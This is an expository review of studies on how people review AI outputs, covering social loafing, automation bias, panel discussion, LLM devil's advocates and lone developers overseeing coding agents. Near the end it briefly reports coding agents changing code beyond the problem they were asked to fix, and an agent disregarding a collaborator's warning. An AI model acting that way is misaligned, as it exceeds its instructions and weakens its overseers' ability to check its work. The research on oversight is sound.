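Steiner counted tools among a group's resources, so we can calculate a panel's potential without deciding whether an AI is a tool or a member. If an AI catches 80% of bugs, an engineer catches 60% and they miss bugs independently, together they can catch 92% when one objection is enough to flag a bug. If they catch fewer, the distinction affects how we explain the shortfall. Motivation loss can occur only when members share a task, so it can't be the cause if the AI is just a tool, like a spellchecker.

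People often apply social rules to machines, which supports counting an AI as a member of the group. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, cite research in which people were polite to computers, assigned them a gender and readily saw them as team partners. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of people hold discussions with an AI agent on video calls. When the agent appeared at the table with them, social norms pressured the pairs to engage with it. An engineer and an AI also share a result, since a bug that either catches counts for both.

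The argument against treating a machine as a teammate is that it can't judge its partner, resent doing all the work or feel let down. The ethicist Kathleen Richardson, quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, rejects the idea that people collaborate with robots. She thinks workers do what they have always done: "where they think a tool can do something, they let it". Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues (2020) report in *Sharing a work team with robots* that robot co-workers make people identify less with their team.

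Both sides could be partly right, because only some of the four reasons people put less effort into group work require a partner with feelings.

| Reason | Could it apply with a machine as partner? |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes, if managers see only the joint result |
| Free riding | Yes, if the engineer expects the machine to catch the bug |
| Sucker effect | Probably not, because a machine doesn't shirk to exploit anyone |
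| Diffusion of responsibility | Only if people think a machine can be responsible |

The evidence suggests that people do not readily pass responsibility to a machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had about 1,800 people imagine a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being the human member. This was apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently.

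This counts against a simple diffusion of responsibility, but it compares working with an AI to working with a human partner, not to working alone. A reviewer might feel more responsible beside an AI than beside a colleague and still feel less responsible than when working alone. Blaming someone for an imaginary mistake is also different from working hard to prevent a real one.

### A robot as the first checker

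Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) ran an early test of loafing with a machine in *Social Loafing with Robots*. Participants worked beside a person or a robot, filling gift bags with cotton balls of a given number and colour. Sometimes they worked separately, and sometimes they and their partner put the bags in a shared box and participants expected a joint evaluation. Sharing the box did not change how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made with either partner.

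Participants reported making the least effort when they shared the box with the robot. Their output didn't show this drop in effort, so either the drop was too small to matter or counting bags was too crude a measure. Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner. The collective effort model predicts that people loaf less when their partner is weak, so the experiment may have been unlikely to produce loafing.

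Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch gave their robot a much better record. They asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The students had to sharpen the blurred pictures with the mouse, as in Cymek's letter search.

Of the 42 students, 22 worked alone. The other 20 checked boards after Panda, an industrial robot arm. They had watched it move a webcam over some boards and could hear it working behind a partition. Red marks on their screens supposedly showed the defects it had found, and the students had to find any it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The experimenters had scripted the marks, and the robot inspected nothing. In each of the first three blocks of 80 boards, the marks covered all 24 defects. In the last block, they covered 19, leaving five for the student to find.

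People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people following the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in search time or the area they inspected. Both uncovered about 90% of each board and gradually sped up, from about 19 seconds per board to 11. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

People following the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards, but Cymek and colleagues suggest they paid less attention to what they saw. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with an automated assistant, people opened the information they needed to detect an error, missed the error anyway, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. If this is right, records of which files an engineer opened and for how long would not reveal the loss.

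The robot and the student together still found many more defects than either did alone. The table is based on the assumption that students left the robot's correct marks in place.

| Who inspected the boards | Defects found in a block of 24 |
|---|---|
| Robot alone, last block | 19.0 |
| Person alone, average block | 19.3 |
| Robot, then a person, last block | 22.3 |
| The same, if the person had found as many as people alone | 23.2 |

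The loss, whatever caused it, was about one defect in 24. It was small because the robot missed few defects. Among those it missed, the only ones where a second check could help, the students' detection rate fell from 85% to 66%.

### Did the students loaf?

The evidence that following the robot made any difference is borderline, and weaker than it first appears. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of .029 with a Z of −1.83, which fits only a one-sided test, meaning a test for a decline but not for an improvement. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about .06 or .07, though a one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted a decline. A two-sided comparison of averages instead of ranks, calculated from the published figures, gives a p-value of about .03.

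The scores also varied more among people following the robot, with a standard deviation of 1.59 against 0.92. If they had all had the same 66% chance of finding each defect, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.06. So some of them probably missed most of the five defects while others missed hardly any, rather than everyone becoming slightly less attentive.

Even if the difference is real, it may have causes other than loafing. In the first three blocks, people working alone found roughly 58 defects, while people following the robot encountered no unmarked defects in 240 boards. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, as unmarked defects were for this group. The red marks may also have drawn these people's eyes away from the rest of the board. Either effect could occur in someone who used the robot as a tool and felt solely responsible for the result.

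A long run without unmarked targets doesn't always make people miss later ones. It had no clear effect on the second inspectors in Cymek's letter search, but the marks disappeared altogether in the last block, which may have warned them that something had changed. The robot in the other experiment kept marking most defects, so people had less reason to suspect its five misses. Another difference is that the supposed partner in the letter search was human, and neither experiment compared a human partner with a machine.

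The experimenters also did not assign students to the groups at random. They advertised one study about working with robots and another about visual inspection, so students who liked robots may have ended up in the group that inspected after the robot. Finally, the statistical tests of search time and area left out the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything.

### Telling loafing from automation bias

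Loafing and automation bias can both lead a reviewer to miss the same error, but only loafing depends on sharing the task. An engineer who is solely responsible for the result can still show automation bias.

In practice, automation bias and loafing overlap. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), mental shortcuts lead people to hand responsibility for decisions to automated systems, and people who feel accountable are less prone to automation bias. Accountability also reduces loafing, so if making reviewers accountable improves their work, that alone doesn't show which of the two problems they had.

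An experiment could separate them by changing only what reviewers believe about responsibility. Every engineer would review the same AI-written changes with planted bugs, knowing that an AI with a given track record had reviewed them too. Half would learn that a bug counts as caught if either they or the AI reports it. The other half would learn that only their own report counts. Some engineers in each half would see the AI's comments.

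| | Only the engineer's report counts | Either report counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's comments hidden | Baseline | A drop suggests loafing |
| AI's comments visible | A drop suggests automation bias, distraction by the comments or the rarity of other bugs | A further drop suggests loafing |

The experimenters would count only bugs that the AI had missed, and would trace every miss to an individual engineer in all four groups, so that anonymity couldn't explain a difference. They would need about 80 engineers under each belief to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.44 standard deviations, the average Karau and Williams found. The circuit-board experiment had about a quarter as many people per group.

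*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested whether people review code differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Participants reviewed four Python files containing planted faults while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Some saw passages labelled with the name of an invented AI tool, while others saw the same passages without a label. The label led reviewers to spend more time but not to look more critically. Believing that a machine wrote the code therefore didn't make them careless, but the study didn't test the effect of believing that a machine had already checked it.

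### Reviewers who see an AI's verdict

Recent experiments on checking AI outputs mostly vary what reviewers see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected evidence, reasoned about it and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work, and focused their analysis on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low.

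Seeing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence helped people when the fact-checker was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the search results and evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, people who saw only these were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

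People who saw only the AI's evidence, and not its verdict, did no worse when the AI was wrong. This points to automation bias rather than loafing, because loafing would make people careless whenever an AI had checked first. The result isn't conclusive, since people who saw no verdict may not have thought of the AI as having checked the sentence at all.

Practice did not solve the problem. In a later round, the people checking were better at the task, but the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing everything, including the fact-checker's verdict and confidence, now lowered their overall accuracy.

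In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler kind of check with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each was correct. Some had to supply the right number for any figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. A person working alone has the same reason to avoid extra typing, so this isn't social loafing either.

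In Beck's experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make people more careful with the rest. People who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures. Separate advertisements could have introduced this kind of difference in attitude into the circuit-board experiment. Everyone in Beck's experiment saw the supposed AI figures, so it can't show how many errors people would have caught without them.

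The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Expertise may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for automation bias, of which nine found it and four did not. All four that did not find it had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. Engineers reviewing their own product are more like the experts. But the physicians in *Do as AI say* who accepted bad advice show that expertise does not fully protect against the bias.

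A human colleague might make people more careful with an AI. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote programs with an AI, either alone or with a human partner. They felt most responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when they had a partner and both could see every prompt and answer. Pairs also used a smaller share of AI-written code. Diffusion of responsibility predicts the opposite, but the participants were still learning to program, and feeling more responsible doesn't necessarily mean they caught more errors.

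### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked more broadly at people working with AI, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a shortfall people often cite as proof that humans and AI work badly together. The combination did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

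Generative AI has not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a successor in which AI agents find, read and code the studies, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Fact-checkers in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) were also less accurate than the AI advising them, at 66% compared with 70%.

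Whether this is process loss depends on what the person could have known. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people who had the AI's advice with 69%. They would have reached 73% by always following the AI, but that is sensible only for someone who knows the AI is more accurate. Someone who didn't know which was more accurate, and tossed a coin whenever they and the AI disagreed, would have averaged 64%. A group's potential depends on what its members know, so part of the shortfall from 73% may be due to missing knowledge rather than process loss.

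Most of these experiments gave people little chance to acquire that knowledge. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten had a condition where people learned the right answers as they went along, and a typical experiment lasted one session of 30 cases. When people received explanations from the AI but no right answers, the human–AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, it did about 0.30 better, though that estimate is uncertain. None of the studies varied this feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the contrast.

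People can also give the AI's advice the wrong weight even when they are trying their hardest. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can make decisions worse if people treat it as independent of what they already know. Suppose an engineer reads a comment in the code and puts the odds that a function is safe at three to one. An AI that has read only the same comment reaches the same odds. If the engineer treats this as separate evidence, they multiply the odds to nine to one and become 90% sure instead of 75%, which may be enough for them to skip the test that would have found the bug. In Steiner's terms, this is a coordination loss, because the engineer made a full effort but combined the two opinions badly.

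A combination can also beat both members and still show process loss. In a bird-identification task from the same set of experiments as the hotel reviews, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. With independent errors, a pair that always chose the right answer when either member had it would have reached 95%. The better member's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a pair's potential when the members make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models did better than groups of either alone, because people and AI made different errors.

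A team can use such differences without having a person recheck everything. Jain and colleagues let their AI fact-checker decide the sentences where it was confident and gave people the other 280 of 1,918. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the AI's evidence. People could not loaf on the confident verdicts because they were not asked to recheck them, but about 125 of those verdicts were wrong, making up roughly three quarters of the errors that remained when people could see the evidence.

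## What is lost when reviewers must discuss and agree?

Most of the panels described so far combined separate verdicts by a fixed rule. Many teams instead ask reviewers who disagree to talk until they reach one decision. Catching a bug is still a disjunctive task, but the panel succeeds only if the engineer who finds the bug convinces the others.

Suppose two engineers each find a share *h* of the bugs, independently of each other. Both find *h*² of them, and exactly one finds another 2*h*(1 − *h*). If a lone finder convinces the other with probability *a*, the panel's hit rate is

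hits = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

False alarms follow the same formula, with *f* in place of *h* and *b* in place of *a*, where *b* is the probability that a mistaken objection prevails. The table uses the 60% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier examples.

| How the two engineers settle a disagreement | Bugs caught | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection counts | 84% | 9.8% |
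| Discussion in which 80% of real bugs and 20% of false alarms prevail | 74% | 2.2% |
| Discussion in which half of each prevail | 60% | 5% |
| Both must object | 36% | 0.25% |

If the engineers settle disagreements no better than a coin toss would, the panel does only as well as one engineer, whatever the hit rate. If they can tell real bugs from imagined ones, they catch more bugs than one engineer and block fewer sound changes. Neither fixed rule for two reviewers achieves both improvements.

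### How a panel loses a bug that someone noticed

Discussion can suppress objections through anchoring, in which people start from the first opinion they hear and adjust it too little. If the first engineer to speak calls a change safe, the second may drop a vague doubt. That doubt might have become an objection if both had written down their verdicts before talking.

A panel can also miss a bug because no one mentions a relevant fact. In a 1985 study cited by Kotalwar and colleagues, Stasser and Titus found that groups are more likely to discuss facts everyone knows than facts only one member knows. Chance alone would produce some of this difference. If two engineers each have an independent 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact both know has a 75% chance of coming up, and a fact only one knows has a 50% chance.

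Suppose one engineer knows that the payment provider repeats failed requests, and the other notices that the new code charges the card on every request. Customers may therefore pay twice, but neither engineer alone has reason to object. No rule for combining their separate verdicts would catch this bug. Discussion raises the panel's potential here, but the panel suffers a coordination loss if either fact goes unmentioned.

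Even when someone states the right answer, the others may reject it, as Torrance's air crews sometimes did when a gunner was right. If a senior and a junior engineer persuaded each other as often as the pilots and gunners persuaded their crews, they would catch 74% of bugs instead of 84%.

Finally, agreeing takes time. Two engineers who each read 100 changes, at five minutes per change, spend nearly 17 hours in total. At the rates above, they disagree on about 13 changes, and discussing each of those for ten minutes adds four and a half hours to the total. Discussing all 100 would add 33 hours, twice the reading time.

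### Groups with an algorithm's advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals on a task that resembles reviewing. They asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm several US states have used for this purpose. After eight practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six more cases alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case by text chat and had to agree on a prediction.

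Rejecting the algorithm's wrong advice corresponds to catching a faulty output, and rejecting its correct advice is a false alarm.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Rejected its wrong advice (hits) | 47% | 32% |
| Rejected its correct advice (false alarms) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups objected less often than individuals did, whether the algorithm was right or wrong. Individuals objected 10 percentage points more often when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right, and groups objected 8 points more often, so discussion made people more reluctant to object without making them better at judging when to object.

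The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.45), and the data are compatible with groups being anywhere from four points worse than individuals to nine points better. The potential gain from grouping was also small. If three people with the individuals' hit and false-alarm rates had voted separately and erred independently, their majority would have been right about 59% of the time. The groups came close to that, so the experiment gives no clear evidence of process loss in overall accuracy.

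However, a review team that tracks only its share of correct decisions can overlook a drop in the number of faulty outputs it catches. The algorithm was wrong on 43% of the cases in the pool, so the groups' extra misses roughly cancelled out the false alarms they avoided. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, groups would decide correctly 72% of the time, compared with 61% for individuals, but they would catch only 32% of faulty outputs, compared with 47% for individuals.

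The chat logs suggest that groups followed the algorithm because its prediction gave members a common starting point and, in some groups, a way to break ties. Many discussions opened with the prediction. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

That tiebreaker changes the combination rule. If reviewers accept an AI's output whenever they can't agree about it, they reject a faulty output only when everyone objects. The two engineers catch 36% of bugs under that rule.

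But groups sometimes overruled the algorithm. In one chat, a member pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed to overrule it. When groups correctly overruled the algorithm, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same, averaging 4.09 out of 5 compared with 3.81. When groups overruled it wrongly, their members were not significantly more confident than individuals. This is modest evidence that discussion can give people better reasons for rejecting an algorithm's advice.

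Discussion also narrowed the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white defendants correctly, while groups judged 57% and 59% correctly. The gap narrowed partly because groups did worse than individuals on white defendants.

The experiment can't show how often a group overruled a member who was right, because nobody recorded the members' separate predictions before the chat. It also doesn't distinguish coordination losses from losses of effort. Members may have followed the algorithm because they had anchored on it, wanted to avoid an argument or were leaving the thinking to others.

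The task also differs from code review because nobody in the chat could check who was right, and people in a pilot study who had no advice were right less than half the time. An engineer who claims to have found a bug can often write a test that makes the program fail. For bugs like that, a correct objection should prevail more often than it did among strangers guessing about reoffending.

### Holding out against a majority

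Experimenters have to record people's answers before anyone else speaks to find out what happens to those who start out right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) did this in *More Isn't Always Better*, with AI advisers in place of colleagues. Their participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend or whether speed daters would want to meet again. They gave an answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and then made a final decision.

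The table shows what participants with three advisers did when they disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Advisers | Kept a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agreed | 21% | 90% |
| | Two against one | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | All three agreed | 42% | 54% |
| | Two against one | 75% | 31% |
| Dating | All three agreed | 32% | 59% |
| | Two against one | 65% | 37% |

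When one AI adviser agreed with them, people kept a right answer about two to three times as often, but they also kept more of their wrong answers. The experimenters did not assign these patterns of agreement, so cases on which all three AIs agreed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

On two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one. With five advisers, they were not significantly more accurate than with one on any task.

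This is indirect evidence about panels, because each person decided alone and nobody had to face a colleague afterwards. Human groups can also exert strong pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiment, which Tsuchiya and Baba recount, people gave a plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials when everyone else had given it.

In a panel of three engineers who each independently find 60% of bugs, about 29% of all bugs are found by only one engineer, who must then discuss the bug with two colleagues who missed it. If the panel always sides with the majority, it rejects all of these bugs.

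### A second opinion without discussion

Reviewers can also see a colleague's verdict without discussing it. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some of the 428 participants in the first experiment also saw another person's verdict on every review, without reasons.

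When the other person usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted its wrong advice 12 percentage points less often but rejected its correct advice 6 points more often. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes would lower accuracy by one to two points, though the measured difference was not significant. Participants took longer over each review when the other person disagreed with the AI more often.

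Second opinions therefore led to more objections, both right and wrong, while the group chats about reoffending led to fewer. Neither clearly improved people's judgement of when the AI was mistaken.

The quality of the second opinions explains part of this. The experimenters chose the people who gave them by how often they agreed with the AI. Those who agreed least were right only about 42% of the time, according to the published agreement rates, and those who agreed most were right about 72% of the time, slightly less than the AI. An experiment with colleagues who were more accurate than the AI might have turned out differently.

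A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether participants thought the second opinion came from a person or another AI. The opinion's content mattered more than its supposed source. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four versions.

In a third experiment with 336 people, those offered second opinions saw them only on request. Just over a third of them asked. The 31 who consulted people who usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong advice, compared with 61% among similar participants who were not offered second opinions. They did not reject significantly more correct advice. Giving opinions on request looks better than showing one every time, but those who asked may have been more careful to begin with.

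### Talking before or after the AI answers

If an AI's answer anchors a discussion, talking first and consulting the AI later might help. Natali, Marconi and colleagues tried both orders in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, with master's students who solved 19 logic puzzles. The experimenters had scripted the AI's answers, 13 right and 6 wrong. Everyone first answered alone. Some groups of four then talked for a minute, saw the AI's answer and had another minute to decide. Others saw the answer first and then talked for two minutes.

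| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 68% |
| One student with the AI | 69% |
| Group that talked before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Group that saw the AI's answer before talking | 79% |

The result is very weak evidence against talking first. The published figures imply that only four groups talked first and three saw the AI's answer first, so chance could easily account for the four-point difference. Groups that saw the answer first also had twice as long to discuss it. Even the advantage of about eight points that all the groups had over individuals could be due to chance.

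The groups that talked first also allow a comparison between discussion and a fixed rule. Natali and colleagues combined the members' separate answers, giving more weight to confident ones, and counted 38 errors in 76 answers. After discussion, the groups made 32 errors, a small process gain over the weighted vote.

However, discussion also gave the members another minute to think. A fair test would give individuals the same extra time, since the copies of a language model improved just as much by revising alone. Discussion removed six errors, and another 13 disappeared after the groups saw the AI's answer and talked again. These figures only weakly support Natali and colleagues' claim that deliberation with peers is the most powerful booster of performance.

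The groups also used more of people's time. A group of four spent three minutes on each puzzle, or 12 minutes of combined time. Four students working separately with the AI could have attempted four puzzles in that time and got 69% of them right. A team with a long backlog might prefer separate reviewers, while one reviewing a few dangerous changes might not.

### An AI that argues back

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-3.5 played this part. The 350 participants, in 120 groups, again predicted reoffending with an algorithm's advice. This time, each person made a prediction before the chat, and each group's decision was the majority of its members' final predictions, so they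 did not have to reach a consensus.

In four versions of the experiment, the model argued against either the algorithm or the group's initial majority, and either posted three questions at the start or kept replying throughout. Only the version that argued against the algorithm and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points.

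That is weak evidence for a remedy. The p-value was 0.047, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four versions. There was also no significant drop in how often the groups followed the algorithm's wrong advice, so it isn't clear that the arguments helped them catch its errors.

The arguments also had drawbacks. Members of these groups wrote about 200 more words than members of unaided groups and rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). They also gave their own performance the lowest ratings, although their groups were the most accurate. A team that asked its reviewers whether the devil's advocate was helping might therefore drop the only version that helped.

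Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model failed to make a convincing case for the minority view, and cite research in which people who sincerely objected were more effective than devil's advocates. An engineer who has found a bug believes it is real and can point to the faulty line. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than the models of 2026, which might argue more persuasively, though possibly for mistaken objections as well as correct ones.

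### When a good objection changes nothing

In the shared-workspace experiment by Kotalwar and colleagues, a team could receive a useful objection and still submit a wrong answer. A language model played all the human collaborators. The agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 with only the simulated data specialist, 0.68 with only the simulated researcher, and 0.63 with both.

The two-member teams' shortfalls are smaller than the standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, so they show only that a single collaborator didn't help. The three-member teams did worst, but they exchanged an average of 6.1 messages, compared with 3.5 for the two-member teams, so a lack of communication doesn't explain their low score.

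In one task, a two-member team had to find the century in which copper use first peaked. The simulated data specialist asked for broader evidence and for a check that the answer matched the question, but the agent did not have to act on these requests. It smoothed the data, picked out a later peak and answered the ninth century BC. The correct answer was the 35th century BC. The team received the warning it needed but did not use it, like a review panel that hears about a bug and still approves the change.

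The three-member teams' score rose to 0.76 when they had a written record of who knew what and particular members could approve or reject certain steps. The score was 0.69 with the written record alone and 0.64 with approvals assigned in advance. These differences are uncertain, but they suggest that sharing knowledge works better when someone can also stop a bad answer.

When teams of an agent and a researcher used only the written record, they sent nearly three times as many messages as before, but their average score fell from 0.68 to 0.64. With both parts in place, the three-member teams sent 18 messages per task, three times as many as before. For real reviewers, that much extra conversation could take longer than the review itself.

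The simulation may also exaggerate how badly people coordinate. Each simulated collaborator could read the team's chat but saw a record of only their own actions, while the agent saw everyone's. Two engineers reviewing the same change can both see the code, its history and each other's comments, so they have a better chance of noticing that a colleague has ignored an objection.

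## Does the model apply to someone who reviews alone?

Often one person, rather than a panel, checks an AI agent's work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Half said they required an extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% said they relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code, and 12% on another AI tool. About a third of respondents were freelance or independent developers, so these figures may not hold for large companies.

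### When process loss is zero by definition

According to Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, a group's performance can differ from its potential because members know that the result also depends on others, or because they interact. Process loss therefore requires more than one person to contribute to the result. Motivation loss also requires a contributor to believe that others are contributing. Coordination loss requires the contributors to divide the work or combine what each has done.

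An engineer who checks an agent's change alone meets none of these conditions. The engineer's potential is what they would achieve alone, which is what they do achieve, so Steiner's subtraction gives a process loss of zero whether they catch nine bugs in ten or approve everything unread.

People can be wrong about whether they are working alone. The students who pulled a rope with sham partners showed a motivation loss even though they were pulling alone. Two engineers who unknowingly review the same change may waste hours finding the same bugs, which is a coordination loss, but neither can be relying on the other.

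### Why lone reviewers miss errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent, each working alone on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). None of the 43 failures is process loss, because nobody shared the work.

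In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers tracked how far participants got in each case.

| What the participant did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
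| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who failed had done some checking of their own, so idleness can't fully explain the failures. But some did hold back. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. This isn't a motivation loss in Steiner's sense, because the participant had no partner whose presence could have reduced that effort.

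Lack of knowledge was probably a bigger problem. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants rarely noticed that they lacked the knowledge they needed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

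Professional developers face the same problem when an agent works in a language they don't know. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most of them with at least seven years' programming experience. One had released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another usually trusted the agent when it used an unfamiliar library. In Steiner's terms, these developers lacked a resource the task demanded, which lowers potential.

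### Automation bias without a partner

People can also miss errors they are able to see. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a flight-simulator study whose result Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes as alarming for cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights alone, half with an automated aid that announced events and half without one. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events that required a response.

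Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Relying on the aid lowered the detection rate from 97% to 59%. Having a partner caused a drop about half as large in the 2016 Berlin experiment, although the two measures differ.

The aid still helped overall because it was usually right. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

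Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). This looks like social loafing if the aid counts as a partner, but the students answered the question after flying and may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. The rarity of these events may also have contributed to the misses. Students without the aid had to notice all 100 events themselves, while those with it had only six to find, scattered over more than an hour.

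Even without an aid, people can miss more rare signals the longer they monitor for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half-hour. But time on task can't explain the difference between the two groups in the flight simulation, because both flew for the same 67 minutes and had the same break.

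The decrement may be smaller in code review, because an engineer can take breaks and a bug stays in the file until someone finds it, whereas Mackworth's signals vanished. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. But participants saw their results halfway through, and the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, so the rise is weak evidence about an engineer who reads correct code all afternoon.

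### More code than one person can read

Sometimes the reviewer has too much to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted coding agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate.

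Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week for reviewing and can carefully read 300 lines an hour. If an agent produces 15,000 lines a week, the engineer can read a fifth of them. If the engineer catches 60% of the bugs in those lines, that is 12% of all the bugs. This result is poor, but it involves no process loss, because the engineer has achieved everything that ten hours allow.

A second engineer who spent ten hours on a different fifth of the code would double the catch to 24%. The gain would come from the extra reading time, not from better teamwork.

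The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found ways to read less. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Others skimmed the code or took passing tests as proof that it was correct. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change something else, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same technology company, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, so practice elsewhere may differ and may have changed since.

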